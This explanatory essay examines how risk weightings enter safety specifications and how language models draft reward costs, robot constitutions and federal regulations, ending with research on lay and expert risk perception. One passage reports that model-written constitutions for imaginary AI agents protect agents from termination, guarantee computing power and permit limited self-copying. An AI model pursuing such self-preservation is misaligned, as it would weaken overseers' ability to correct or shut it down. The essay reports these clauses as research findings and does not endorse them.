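# Whose risk perceptions end up in safety specifications written by language models

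## What a safety specification contains and where a risk weighting enters it

A safety specification is any statement of what a system must avoid and how strictly it must avoid it. Examples include a penalty in a robot's training code, a speed limit, a written rule, a hazard rating for a car and a regulation. Language models now draft penalties, rules, ratings and regulatory text, and each draft sets, explicitly or implicitly, how much one danger counts against another. Suppose an engineer asks a model to write penalties for a warehouse robot that might crush a battery and start a fire, or roll into a worker's path and trip her. The model has to choose how much larger to make the penalty for the fire. If that penalty is high enough relative to the other, the robot will learn to keep well clear of the battery racks, even where the detour runs through the aisle that people walk in.

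One way to weigh hazards is by expected harm, the probability of an event multiplied by the harm it does. A fire that is a thousand times less likely than a trip but does a thousand times as much harm has the same expected harm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Risk* (2007), the word "risk" took on this meaning in risk analysis with a 1975 study of reactor accidents, and some analysts now accept no other. A specification's risk weighting is how heavily it counts one hazard relative to another, for whatever reason, and it may follow expected harm or depart from it.

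Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, use "safety specification" more narrowly, to mean a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable, against which a verifier can check an AI system. They add that it should encode society's criteria for risk, ideally set through collective deliberation. They also rank ways of producing specifications by the safety each would give if it worked, and the ranking includes specifications that AI synthesises and humans audit part by part. An engineer who types a request for robot penalties is not deliberating collectively, and may not audit the result closely.

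### Costs and a budget

The warehouse robot learns by reinforcement learning: it tries things, collects a numerical reward for useful work, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. Most research on making such learning safe uses a framework called the constrained Markov decision process. At every step the robot is in some state and takes an action, and the state changes with probabilities that depend only on that state and action (this is the "Markov" part). Each step yields a reward for the task. Separately, it yields a safety cost, the number the specification charges for a dangerous event or state. The robot needs a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that earns as much reward as possible while the total cost stays, on average, within a cost budget. In symbols:

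$$\max_{\pi} \; J_R(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $r$ and $c$ are the reward and cost of taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, $d$ is the budget, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor that makes later steps count for less unless it equals 1. The symbol $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ means the average over everything that could happen under the policy.

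In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei simulate robots that drive around cluttered floors in episodes of 1,000 steps. Every unsafe step counts as 1 and the limit is 25, so an acceptable robot takes no more than 25 unsafe steps per episode, on average. The researchers call this limit "a human-selected hyperparameter", meaning a setting that somebody picks by hand.

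If we now assign a cost of 4 to each unsafe step and raise the budget to 100, the same policies satisfy the constraint and the same one is best. Multiplying every cost by any positive $k$ makes the total $kJ_C$, and $kJ_C \le kd$ holds exactly when $J_C \le d$ does. This is why *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2026) can assume that all costs lie between −1 and 1 without loss of generality. A cost of 50 in a model-written file can therefore be interpreted only relative to the file's other costs and its budget.

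In the formulation that *VLM-SAFE* (Qu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses for driving, each cost function has its own budget, so each cost can be rescaled together with its budget without affecting the others. For a robot with separate budgets for fires and trips, multiplying both the fire cost and the fire budget by ten makes the ratio of fire cost to trip cost ten times larger but doesn't change the robot's behavior. The ratio therefore doesn't show how the specification weighs fires against trips. That depends on how many of each the two budgets allow. With one shared budget, which Ray and colleagues chose for their experiments, every hazard trades against every other, so the ratio of their costs does show their relative weight.

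### Penalties without a budget

Many designers skip the budget and subtract the cost from the reward:

$$\max_{\pi} \; J_R(\pi) - \lambda J_C(\pi)$$

with $\lambda$ a fixed number. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *E²CFD*, for instance, fold costs that a language model has written into the reward as a penalty term. The rescaling argument fails here. Multiply all the costs by ten and leave the reward alone, and the robot has reason to be more careful, so the ratio of cost to reward now matters as well.

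OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the announcement of those simulated floors, explains the contrast between penalties and constraints with a self-driving car that earns money per trip and pays a fine per collision. With a penalty, the designer fixes the fine in advance, and if trips pay well enough, the car does best by driving recklessly. With a constraint, the designer picks an acceptable collision rate, and the training procedure raises the fine until the car meets that rate.

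Prices set in advance can come out very low. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, took nine published reward functions for self-driving cars and computed the score of two drives: one that crashes halfway to the destination, and one in which the car never leaves its parking space. Seven of the nine gave the crash the higher score. They then asked how often a car could crash before a reward function would rate driving no better than staying parked. None of the nine demanded safer driving than their rough estimate for a legally drunk American driver aged 16 or 17, and the strictest would approve of a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as that. (One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world standards hardly apply.)

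Those numbers are not reliable evidence of anyone's opinion of car crashes. Knox and colleagues contacted designers, and all eight teams that described how they arrived at their rewards had adjusted weights or terms by trial and error until the car learned to drive acceptably. Designers also have a practical reason to keep the collision penalty low, because a car that still drives badly may learn never to move if the penalty is severe. Knox and colleagues answer that a designer can start with a small collision weight and raise it to its true value as the driving improves. Either way, a penalty may reflect what worked in training and reveal little about how its author ranks dangers.

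Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, object to fixed penalties for a related reason. Outsiders can check and contest a stated limit, whereas lowering a penalty coefficient also relaxes the requirement but looks like routine tuning. They also show that the link between a coefficient and behaviour can be very uneven. In their toy problem, the goal is to minimise $\cos x$ for $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$ while keeping $\sin x$ under some limit $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1. The right answer is $x = \arcsin \epsilon$. If a penalty $c \sin x$ replaces the limit, the minimum is at $\pi/2$ for every $c$ below 1, which ignores the limit, and at 0 for every $c$ above 1, which meets the limit but makes $\cos x$ as large as possible. No coefficient gives the right answer. Raising $c$ from 0.2 to 0.9 leaves the minimum at $\pi/2$, while raising it from 0.99 to 1.01 moves it to 0.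 Two model-written penalties that look very different may therefore train the same behaviour, and two that look similar may train different behaviour. Ramirez and colleagues still accept penalties for soft preferences, where there is no firm requirement.

### Five places where a weighting can enter

A risk weighting can enter a safety specification most obviously through the size of the costs, but also through the list of hazards, the line between safe and unsafe, the budget, and the exceptions.

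A hazard missing from the list has a weight of zero. Knox and colleagues, borrowing a phrase from earlier work on AI safety, note that leaving something out "implicitly expresses indifference" to it. For example, a driving reward that includes progress but not passenger comfort may well produce a car that lurches. One of Ray and colleagues' simulated floors contains a fragile vase that the robot can hit without penalty. A hazard can also be listed twice by mistake. A driving reward with separate penalties for collisions and repair bills counts damage to the car twice but harm to a pedestrian only once.

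The line between safe and unsafe determines when a cost applies. On the simulated floors, some hazards are circles, and the robot incurs a cost only when it enters one, however close it passes. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that many driving rewards similarly penalise only collisions, so a near miss scores the same as a wide margin. Other fields deliberately add a safety margin. Food toxicologists, for example, have traditionally set the highest dose allowed for people at a hundredth of the highest dose that did no observable harm to animals. If the warehouse robot must stay three metres from batteries but only one metre from people, those distances are a risk weighting, even if the cost of entering either zone is the same.

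Assigning equal costs is also a weighting. If every unsafe step has a cost of 1, touching a vase counts as much as colliding with a moving object. Some of the driving rewards in the review vary the penalty by whether the car hits a pedestrian, a vehicle or a fixed obstacle, and the review includes a suggestion to scale it with speed at impact. Designers have little official guidance on how large these penalties should be. The same review finds that the main safety standards for road vehicles do not define safety in a form that a reward function can use. Knox and colleagues found no research on how to measure whether a reward function fits the interests of the people it affects, and they expect the right weights to differ between regions with different driving cultures.

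The budget sets overall strictness. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that any budget above zero makes the costs soft constraints, while a budget of zero turns every non-zero cost into a hard ban. A zero budget therefore forbids a hazard with a cost of 1 as strictly as one with a cost of 1,000, and the sizes of the non-zero costs no longer matter.

What the budget limits also matters. A limit on average total cost treats rare severe events as equal to frequent mild ones, a problem raised in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024). A policy can also meet its budget on average and still take isolated unsafe actions, so *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) converts the remaining budget into a limit on each action. A specification can instead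 cap the probability of ever leaving a set of safe states. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this is not equivalent to capping expected cost. Under this cap, a brief lapse counts as much as a long one. Choosing among these limits is partly a choice about how to weigh catastrophes against nuisances, and that choice does not appear in a table of costs.

Moral philosophers discuss exceptions under what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the exemption problem. If everyone had a right not to be exposed to risk by others, and that right had no exceptions, nobody could drive through a town. The right must therefore sometimes give way, and somebody has to decide when. One proposal is reciprocity, under which you may expose me to the risk of your driving because I may expose you to mine, provided the whole arrangement is fair and works to my advantage.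 A rule that keeps the warehouse robot in its lane "except to let a person pass" reflects a different weighting of risk from one that adds "or when orders are late". In code, an exception can be a cost function that drops to zero in certain states, or a looser limit in those states. Written rules and regulations often have no cost function, so their exceptions presumably carry more of the weighting.

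### Probability, harm and value

Suppose the model does assign a far larger penalty to the fire than to the trip. The difference could reflect a judgement that fires are likely, that they injure many people badly, or that an injury by fire is worse than an equally severe injury from a fall. The first two are beliefs that accident records can correct, while the third is a value judgement.

In the simplest case the cost of an event is a product:

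$$c = p \times h \times v$$

where $p$ is the probability that the event leads to harm, $h$ is the size of that harm in some natural unit such as injuries or deaths, and $v$ is the value the author places on avoiding one unit. The ratio between two costs is then the product of three ratios, and any number of combinations give the same result. A tenfold premium on fires could be all belief or all value.

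The right value of $p$ depends on which event the cost applies to. If the cost applies to the fire itself, $p$ should be 1, because the average in $J_C$ already accounts for how often fires happen. A writer who raises the cost because fires seem likely has counted probability twice. But many costs apply to an earlier event, such as driving too close to the racks, and these should include the probability that the event ends in a fire.

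The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws a similar distinction between pessimism and cautiousness. A pessimist gives bad outcomes a higher probability than the evidence supports. A cautious person can have every probability right and still avoid the worst outcome, even if the average result is worse. The encyclopedia's example compares a 1 in 1,000 chance that one person dies with a 1 in 100,000 chance that fifty people die. The expected deaths are 0.001 and 0.0005, so anyone who values deaths equally and adds them up must prefer the second gamble. Many people would choose the first. To write that preference into a specification with an expected-cost budget, its author would have to give the fifty-death accident more than a hundred times the weight of the single death, which is more than twice the weight per life. That extra weight would not involve a mistake about the probabilities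 or the number of dead.

Some institutions write $v$ down separately. In 2020, the US Department of Transportation used a value of 11.6 million dollars per statistical life to price small reductions in the risk of death. Knox and colleagues suggest that driving rewards could use money as their common unit for the same purpose. When $v$ is written down, the remaining disagreements are mostly about facts. A single figure values every death equally, so an author who thinks some deaths are worse than others would need several figures.

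The split is less clear in practice, because values also affect what people are prepared to believe. An airline with inconclusive evidence of an engine defect should act as though the defect were real, since a needless delay is a much smaller error than a crash. A high $p$ for a poorly understood hazard may reflect the evidence alone, or it may already include a safety margin.

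## How language models write penalties, rules and regulations

A language model rarely writes a safety specification alone. People write the prompt, pick the test data and accept or reject the result, and sometimes a program merges several drafts into one. Any of these steps can change how much weight each risk gets. If the final text gives one danger far too much weight, the cause may be the model, the people who instructed it, or a merging formula that nobody realised was weighing dangers.

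### Cost functions that a model writes and scores

Wang and colleagues believed their 2024 system, E²CFD, was the first to use a language model to write cost functions for safe reinforcement learning. They give the model a description of the task, the safety requirement and the code of the original reward and cost functions. The model writes several candidate cost functions, and people add some rough ones so that the starting set isn't all bad. A program discards any code that doesn't run, and a human reviewer rejects functions that plainly contradict the safety requirement.

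The robot then trains briefly with each surviving function, and a scoring function rates how well it does. Normally a person would write the scoring function, because it settles how much a finished task is worth against a dangerous moment. Wang and colleagues have the language model write it instead, to save effort and to make the system easier to adapt to new requirements. The scores then become weights. If the candidates are $f_1, \dots, f_n$ and their normalised scores are $s_1, \dots, s_n$, the new cost function is

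$$f^w = \sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i f_i$$

The system adds this function to the reward, trains and scores the robot again, and keeps the function if it beats the best one so far. It then gives the best function to the language model as a starting point for the next round of candidates.

Suppose the warehouse robot has two candidate penalty functions. The first assigns a penalty of 10 to a fire and 1 to a trip, and the second assigns 2 to each. With scores of 0.7 and 0.3, the combined function assigns 7.6 to a fire and 1.3 to a trip, a ratio of nearly 6 to 1. Swapping the scores lowers the ratio to about 2.6 to 1. Neither the engineer nor the model has to decide how much worse a fire is than a trip. The ratio depends on which candidate trained the better-scoring robot, and a candidate can score well for reasons unrelated to fires, such as penalties that change smoothly and so make learning easier.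 The human reviewer is unlikely to object, since both ratios are consistent with an instruction to avoid fires and trips.

Wang and colleagues tested E²CFD on one task, in which a simple simulated robot drives to a goal past fixed hazards. They compared it with five established algorithms for safe reinforcement learning, using three random seeds. With a cost budget of 10, four of the five met the budget, and E²CFD had the lowest cost. With a budget of zero, E²CFD came closest to no violations. It also did better than the best hand-designed cost functions.

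Wang and colleagues also had the language model write two scoring functions for the same task. A robot trained without any safety cost finished every run and entered a hazard 0.22 times per run. With the first scoring function, applied late in training, the robot finished every run and never entered a hazard. With the second, it finished 86.7% of runs and entered a hazard 0.013 times per run. Three seeds are too few to conclude much from the difference in hazard entries, but the drop in finished runs suggests that rewriting the scoring function can affect performance. The task has only one type of hazard, so it cannot show how the system would weigh a fire against a tripping hazard. Wang and colleagues leave tasks with several safety constraints to future research.

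### Costs of 0 or 1

A later method gives every unsafe state the same penalty. In *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026) have a language model write a function that returns 1 for an unsafe state and 0 for a safe one, and the robot has to keep its total at zero. Any weighting of risks therefore depends on which states the function counts as unsafe.

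The robots of Xue and colleagues learn from recordings that contain few accidents or none, as happens when operators always stop a robot just before it crashes. Some recorded states look safe even though an accident can no longer be avoided, such as when a robot is sliding towards a wall too fast to brake. To find these states, the method simulates what could happen next, using a model of the robot's movements learned from the same recordings. The simulation becomes less accurate with every step. A simulated robot reaches the boundary between safe and unsafe states in fewer steps if that boundary sits a little outside the real danger, so the researchers tell the language model to be "a little more conservative" and to count near-violations as unsafe. This safety margin compensates for the simulation's inaccuracy and does not reflect how bad an accident would be.

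Each draft then faces two checks. It should flag all of 100 states known to be unsafe, and it should also flag between 10% and 30% of the states known to be safe. If it fails, the language model receives the percentage and tries again. In one task, a robot pushes a box around a floor with hazards and pillars. The instructions define it as unsafe to come within 0.3 metres of a hazard or to touch a pillar. OpenAI's o4-mini produced three drafts:

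| Draft | Unsafe distance from a hazard | Unsafe distance from a pillar | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.30 m | 0.45 m | flagged 2% of safe states, too few |
| Second | 0.60 m | 0.75 m | flagged 40% of safe states, too many |
| Third | 0.45 m | 0.60 m | final version |

In every draft, the robot must stay 15 centimetres further from a pillar than from a hazard. Part of that gap may be physical. A pillar can have a radius of up to about 0.3 metres, and the robot has no collision sensor, so it still measures some distance when it touches one. But o4-mini set the size of the gap. Xue and colleagues set only the overall strictness, because their feedback concerned the total share of safe states flagged. A function with a very wide margin around pillars and almost none around hazards might have met the same target.

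In another of their examples, the language model relied more on data, using recorded violations to set a safety margin. A walking robot must not exceed a certain speed, and the model first put the cutoff 5% below the limit. That cutoff missed two of the 100 unsafe states, because the robot's observations give its speed only at the end of each step and it may have been faster in between. A 10% margin still missed one, so the model moved to 15%. However, the example had only one hazard, so the model did not have to divide anything between hazards.

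Xue and colleagues added their method to an existing algorithm, FISOR, and tried both versions on 17 simulated tasks. The original was acceptably safe on none of them and the new version on 15, but the average reward fell from 0.50 to 0.14 on a normalised scale. The robot did something dangerous more often when they dropped a short instruction to be conservative from the prompt, and when they used DeepSeek R1 instead of o4-mini or Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did about equally well.

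### Robot constitutions

A robot constitution is a list of rules in ordinary language that goes into the prompt of the AI model controlling a robot. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues at Google DeepMind generate such lists from photographs. They start with harmless pictures of homes and offices. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro proposes a change that would make the scene dangerous, such as adding a small child or a chainsaw, and an image generator makes the change. Gemini then writes instructions a robot might receive in the new scene, some desirable and some not, and rules to prevent the bad outcomes. One rule is "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being."

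The listed hazards are therefore ones that Gemini generated for those rooms. Sermanet and colleagues also had real accident records, covering 338,265 injuries from 2023 and collected by emergency departments at about 100 American hospitals. They used these records to write test questions, but took the rules in their constitutions entirely from the altered photographs. They also re-weighted the injuries by type to get a more varied set of questions. That makes sense for a test, but dangers then don't appear in the questions in proportion to how often they hurt people.

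Merging the rules removes more information about frequency. The most successful method goes through a long list and adds a rule only if the constitution doesn't already cover it and the rule creates no ethical conflict. A danger that appears in Gemini's output for a thousand photographs presumably ends up with about as many rules as one that appears for a single photograph.

The language model can then amend the result. It generates a case in which following a rule would be wrong, rewrites the rule to handle that case, and repeats. Sermanet and colleagues illustrate this with the first of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human being. Taken literally, this law would stop a robot from performing life-saving surgery, so the amended version adds the idea of minimising harm. The exception is sensible, but a robot that minimises harm has to compare harms,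 and the amendment doesn't specify how. Because the model generates the cases, it also determines which exceptions are considered.

Many of the generated rules are just as open to interpretation. The first rule in one 64-rule constitution groups "humans and other living beings" together, and a later one requires the robot to respect people's property. Those rules favour saving a dog over an expensive machine, but the first rule doesn't rank a dog against a child, so the model controlling the robot has to. In a live demonstration, a model checking instructions against a constitution objected to cutting a banana because it was a fragile item. Sermanet and colleagues conclude that constitutions only work when combined with common sense, which has to come from the model.

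Sermanet and colleagues built a benchmark called ASIMOV to compare constitutions. It consists mostly of questions about whether an instruction is undesirable in a given situation. People voted on 1,140 of the validation items, and a constitution's score is the rate at which a model using it agrees with them. The best generated constitution averaged 84.3%, with 87.7% in normal use and 80.9% when the prompt told the model to swap its ideas of good and bad. Without a constitution, Gemini scored 83.6% and 33.6% respectively. The constitution therefore added about four percentage points in normal use and about 47 with the swapped prompt, although the comparison is slightly unfair because the model without a constitution had to answer a vaguer question. The three-word constitution "Do no harm" scored 86.3% in normal use, even though three words can hardly specify how to weigh risks. Sermanet and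 colleagues suggest that such scores may reflect the underlying model more than the constitution.

The benchmark also gives little information about how a constitution weighs one danger against another. Voters may agree that a robot shouldn't leave a lit stove unattended and that a caretaker shouldn't leave a wet floor without a warning sign, but a yes-or-no label doesn't record which is worse. Two constitutions could match every label and still rank those dangers in opposite orders. The labels also don't represent world opinion. Sermanet and colleagues write that voters should match the people a robot will serve, and that collecting labels from many places and groups was beyond the scope of their study. They expect a global exercise would probably find cultural differences.

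The researchers want people to review and edit every constitution before using it. That would take a lot of work for their highest-scoring constitution, which has 128 rules and runs to about 300,000 characters, the length of a short novel. Another, with 32 rules and 12,545 characters, scored 82.3%. The lower score seems worth accepting for anyone who intends to read the whole text.

### Federal regulations

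In January 2026 the investigative news organisation ProPublica reported, based on department records and interviews with six staff members, that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft federal regulations with Google's Gemini. The department's rules cover aircraft, gas pipelines and trains that carry toxic chemicals, so a bad weighting could do far more damage in them than in a simulated robot.

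The department had shown the technology to more than 100 employees the month before. According to people who attended, the presenter said Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing regulations. He asked the audience for a topic, typed some keywords and got back something that looked like a notice of proposed rulemaking, the document in which an agency announces a planned rule and its reasons. One employee recalled that the regulatory text was missing. A few keywords don't specify how to weigh dangers, so any weighting in a draft produced this way would come from Gemini. In real use, staff would presumably supply much more than keywords.

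The main attraction of Gemini was speed. Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, told colleagues that getting a draft rule out of it should take no more than 20 minutes, and that he wanted to go from an idea to a complete draft, ready for White House review, in 30 days. "We don't even need a very good rule on XYZ," he said, according to meeting notes. Some employees were appalled, and one called the plan "wildly irresponsible". Mike Horton, the department's former acting chief AI officer, compared it to having a high school intern write the rules and predicted that people would get hurt. Bridget Dooling, who studies administrative law at Ohio State University, thought it reasonable to try the tools, but with a lot of scepticism.

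One employee remembered the presenter describing most of what goes into the preambles of these documents as "word salad". The preamble, however, is where an agency explains why it chose one limit over another and what it assumed about costs, deaths and injuries. If the department counts a death in a plane crash more heavily than a death on the road, the preamble is the natural place to find out. A model that generates a preamble to fit a finished rule can produce plausible reasons that played no part in choosing the limit. (People can do this too, of course, and lawyers are good at it.)

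By January, the department had already used AI to draft a rule for the Federal Aviation Administration, according to an employee who had been briefed on it. The rule was still unpublished, so outsiders couldn't see what it gave weight to. The plan relies on staff to catch errors, but the department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since the start of the second Trump administration, including more than 100 lawyers.

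The department has since adopted formal rules for its own use of AI. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026) is dated 26 August, although the line for its effective date still contains a blank. When employees use AI for a final action document, a "qualified and responsible employee" must review and validate the results. This commitment is stronger than any ProPublica reported from the meetings, but the policy does not require the reviewer to check how a draft weighs one danger against another. The department will also destroy prompts and outputs after seven days. Employees must first copy any official records into a proper archive, so a draft's history survives only if someone files it as a record.

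Newhouse (2026), in *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, described mounting concern in July that AI could make agency decisions harder to explain and defend. Some of that concern is about removing rules. Skerry, in *Trump's AI-ification of the Rulemaking Process*, describes SweetREX, a tool that finds regulations to abolish and drafts the documents to do so, with human oversight at the agency's discretion. Skerry writes for Public Citizen, an advocacy group that opposes such uses, and adds that it is unclear whether the government has used the tool. If it has, officials would still have chosen the main criterion, because SweetREX is supposed to look for rules that fit the president's instruction to rescind unlawful regulations. But a test of lawfulness does not measure how much harm a safety rule prevents, and abolishing the rule lowers the weight given to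 the danger it covered, possibly to zero.

### The same brief, six models

None of these projects shows clearly how much a draft depends on the choice of model. *Can AI agents make law?* (Ricaud and Galushko, 2026) comes closer. In April 2026 the researchers asked models from six families to write a constitution for an imaginary nation of AI agents. In each session a single model played all the characters in a debate, including an idealist, a pragmatist, a libertarian and a neutral secretary, who wrote the final draft. The researchers sorted the 627 clauses in the 40 resulting constitutions into 11 themes. A constitution for an imaginary nation is very different from safety rules for a warehouse, but the clauses include bans and limits, and every model worked from much the same brief.

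The drafts had much in common. For example, all or most of them protected agents from arbitrary termination and guaranteed a minimum of computing power. But each model family had its own emphasis. About 20% of DeepSeek's and Gemini's clauses covered red lines and harm, compared with about 8% for Mistral and Z-AI. Half of Z-AI's clauses covered the freedom of agents to think and express themselves, compared with 12% for OpenAI's GPT-OSS.

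These percentages are rough, because Z-AI took part in only four sessions and the two researchers agreed on 64 of the 100 sample clauses they sorted independently. But the largest gaps are probably real. More fundamentally, the number of clauses on a theme doesn't measure how strictly a constitution treats it, since a single absolute prohibition may matter more than ten vague clauses. All 40 constitutions ban "digital slavery", but only 12 clauses carry that label, because each clause could have only one label and most of the bans fell under another.

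The set-up of the debate also influenced the drafts. The Global Digital Rights Expert character supplied 36% of the clauses that Ricaud and Galushko could trace to a source, compared with about 15% for each of the other regular debaters. They attribute this to alphabetical order. The expert's file came first in the folder, so the expert's proposals headed the secretary's list in every session. An authoritarian character, meant to act as an opponent, appeared in half the sessions but had no detectable effect on the balance of themes, and in two of the model families it voted for everything.

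Some clauses set exact numbers without giving reasons. One lets an agent use at most 2% of its computing power per day on copying itself, and requires the approval of 70% of a certain group of agents for anything beyond routine maintenance. Other clauses are vague. Of the 86 that deal with ending an agent, only 18 specify who may do it, and about two-fifths contain no test beyond the word "arbitrary". In a real regulation, the official or court applying the rule would have to do the weighting that such clauses leave out.

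### Where a skewed weighting would show

A skew is easiest to see in the functions that Xue and colleagues' method produces. Anyone who opens the file can see that the threshold is 0.60 metres for pillars and 0.45 metres for hazards, and can ask why. But somebody has to think of comparing the two numbers, because a draft can pass both automatic checks whatever their ratio.

The finished cost function from E²CFD is also code, so an engineer could run it on a fire and a trip and compare the two costs. Explaining the ratio between them would be much harder, because it would require the candidates, the scores and the scoring function from every round. The human reviewer sees the candidates before the system combines them, so nobody reviews the ratio that the robot trains on.

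A reader can spot a missing hazard or a strange exception in a constitution if it is short enough to read. The text mostly doesn't show which rules take priority over others. To find out, a tester would have to put the robot's model in situations where two rules conflict, record which one it follows, and repeat the tests whenever the model changes.

Regulations ought to be the most open of all, because agencies publish their reasons and usually let the public comment on a draft. If a published rule contains an explicit value for a death or an injury, critics can check it against the agency's other rules. But once the prompts and early drafts are gone, critics can judge only whether the stated reasons are good, not whether a limit came from an engineer's calculation or from Gemini's first attempt.

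Giving the same brief to several models, as Ricaud and Galushko did, would expose some skews that no single draft reveals. If one model sets a penalty for fire ten times as large as the others do, an engineer has a reason to look more closely. The method fails when the models share the same skew. In 27 of the 40 sessions, the constitution contained no provision about humans, and most of the clauses that did mention them came from Gemini and Mistral. Ricaud and Galushko noticed this because they were already looking for mentions of humans. To find a skew that all the models share, an engineer needs to compare the drafts with an outside source, such as accident statistics or the opinions of the people at risk.

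## How lay and expert judgements of risk differ

The opinions of the people at risk can contradict accident statistics. In an American survey from the 1970s, members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, and a group of students both ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while a group of risk assessment professionals ranked it 20th. The professionals ranked X-rays 7th, and the League members ranked them 22nd. A model-written draft of a safety specification that matches one group's judgements of risk will look badly skewed to the other.

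The ranks alone don't show whether the groups disagree about facts, such as how many people each technology kills, or about values, such as whether dying in a reactor accident is worse than dying in other ways.

### How psychologists measure perceived risk

Research on risk perception grew out of the dispute over nuclear power. In 1969 the American engineer Chauncey Starr tried to work out from public records which risks society already accepted. He plotted the risks of various activities against their benefits and found that the points fell along two lines, one for voluntary activities and one for involuntary ones. For the same benefit, people accepted roughly a thousand times more risk from the voluntary activities. Sailing your own boat would count as voluntary and travelling on a car ferry as involuntary. But as Sjöberg (2002) points out in *Perceived information technology risks and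 attitudes*, nobody is really forced onto a ferry. Starr may therefore have found a real difference but given it the wrong name, since control would explain the contrast between the boat and the ferry at least as well.

Psychologists then began asking people directly, an approach called the psychometric paradigm. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein ran the survey of 30 hazards and reported it in *Rating the Risks* (1979). Besides the League members and students, they recruited 15 experts and members of the Active Club, a community service group of business and professional people. Each person ranked the hazards by risk, gave the least risky one a 10, and rated the others relative to it. A rating of 200 meant "20 times as risky as the least risky item". The ratings are therefore ratios of perceived risk, much like the ratio between two safety costs that share a budget.

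The same people also rated each hazard on nine traits, including whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether they can control it, and whether it kills many people at once. Many of these traits go together. A risk that people take voluntarily, for example, usually seems familiar and controllable. The researchers used factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a few underlying dimensions behind many correlated ratings, and found that two were enough. Slovic's *Perception of Risk* (1987), which made the table of 30 hazards famous, calls them dread and unknown risk. A hazard scores high on dread if it seems uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal and unfairly distributed. It scores high on unknown risk if it seems new, unobservable, delayed in its effects and poorly understood.

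All four groups, expert and lay, gave similar trait ratings. They rated nuclear power at or near the bad end of every trait and X-rays much better. Lay risk ratings rose with dread and with the chance that a mishap would be fatal, but expert risk ratings were unrelated to any of the nine traits. Expert ratings instead followed the number of deaths per year, for the 25 hazards where the researchers could find an estimate. The correlation was 0.92 for experts, where 1 would be a perfect match, and between 0.50 and 0.62 for the lay groups.

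In *Perception of Risk*, Slovic argues that lay and expert judgements differ because the two groups use the word "risk" differently. Lay people asked to estimate annual deaths can give figures roughly like the experts', but when asked about "risk" they also consider a hazard's catastrophic potential, its threat to future generations and other things that a death count leaves out.

### What people get wrong about deaths

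Some lay estimates of how many people die from a given cause are very inaccurate. In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) asked people to estimate how many Americans die each year from 41 causes. To give one group a sense of scale, the researchers told them that motor vehicle accidents kill 50,000 people a year. Some of that group's estimates appear below as geometric means, which extreme answers distort less than they distort ordinary averages.

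| Cause of death | Actual deaths per year | Estimated deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| Tornado | 90 | 688 |
| Flood | 205 | 863 |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 |
| Fire and flames | 7,380 | 3,814 |
| Accidental falls | 17,425 | 2,585 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 |
| All cancer | 328,000 | 47,523 |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 |

Across all 41 causes of death, people's estimates rose with the true figures, but much too slowly. They overestimated deaths from causes that kill fewer than about 800 people a year and underestimated deaths from more common ones. Relative to this pattern, their estimates were also consistently too high for tornadoes, floods, pregnancy and cancer, and too low for asthma, diabetes and heart disease.

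A second group, who were told instead that electrocution kills 1,000 people a year, gave lower estimates for 34 of the 41 causes. Their average estimate for diabetes deaths was 1,019, less than half the first group's. But the two groups made nearly the same errors on particular causes, with a correlation of 0.91. The way the question is asked therefore affects the public's absolute estimates much more than their relative errors.

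The news is one likely source of these errors. In the local daily paper that Lichtenstein and colleagues surveyed, homicide received over 5,000 inches of coverage and diabetes none. Diabetes killed twice as many people as homicide, but the first group thought homicide killed about four times as many. This doesn't prove that newspapers caused the mistake, since editors and readers may find the same deaths memorable. Telling people to avoid such biases did not improve their estimates.

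Errors of this kind can look like value judgements once they are in a specification. The table includes both of the warehouse robot's hazards, fires and falls. Falls killed more than twice as many people as fires, but the first group estimated that fires killed about one and a half times as many as falls. If an engineer set the total penalty for each hazard in proportion to those estimates, the specification would penalize each actual fire death about 3.5 times as heavily as each actual death from a fall. With the second group's estimates, the figure would be about 2.5. An outsider might conclude that the engineer thought burning was a worse way to die, when the engineer had only got the numbers wrong.

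### Telling errors from values

To tell whether lay people and experts disagree only about facts, a researcher needs to ask the same lay people how many deaths they expect from each hazard and how risky they think it is. If their risk ratings follow their own death estimates, any disagreement with experts is about facts. If they expect the same number of deaths from two hazards but rate their risks very differently, their ratings reflect more than expected deaths.

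*Rating the Risks* concluded that the potential for a huge accident explained much or all of the gap between how risky people rated nuclear power and its death count. Participants estimated the deaths in an average year and how many times worse a disastrous year would be. Almost 40% expected more than 10,000 deaths if next year were disastrous for nuclear power, and over a quarter expected at least 100,000. The main official study of reactor accidents at the time estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths, with odds of about 2,000,000 to 1 against it in any given year.

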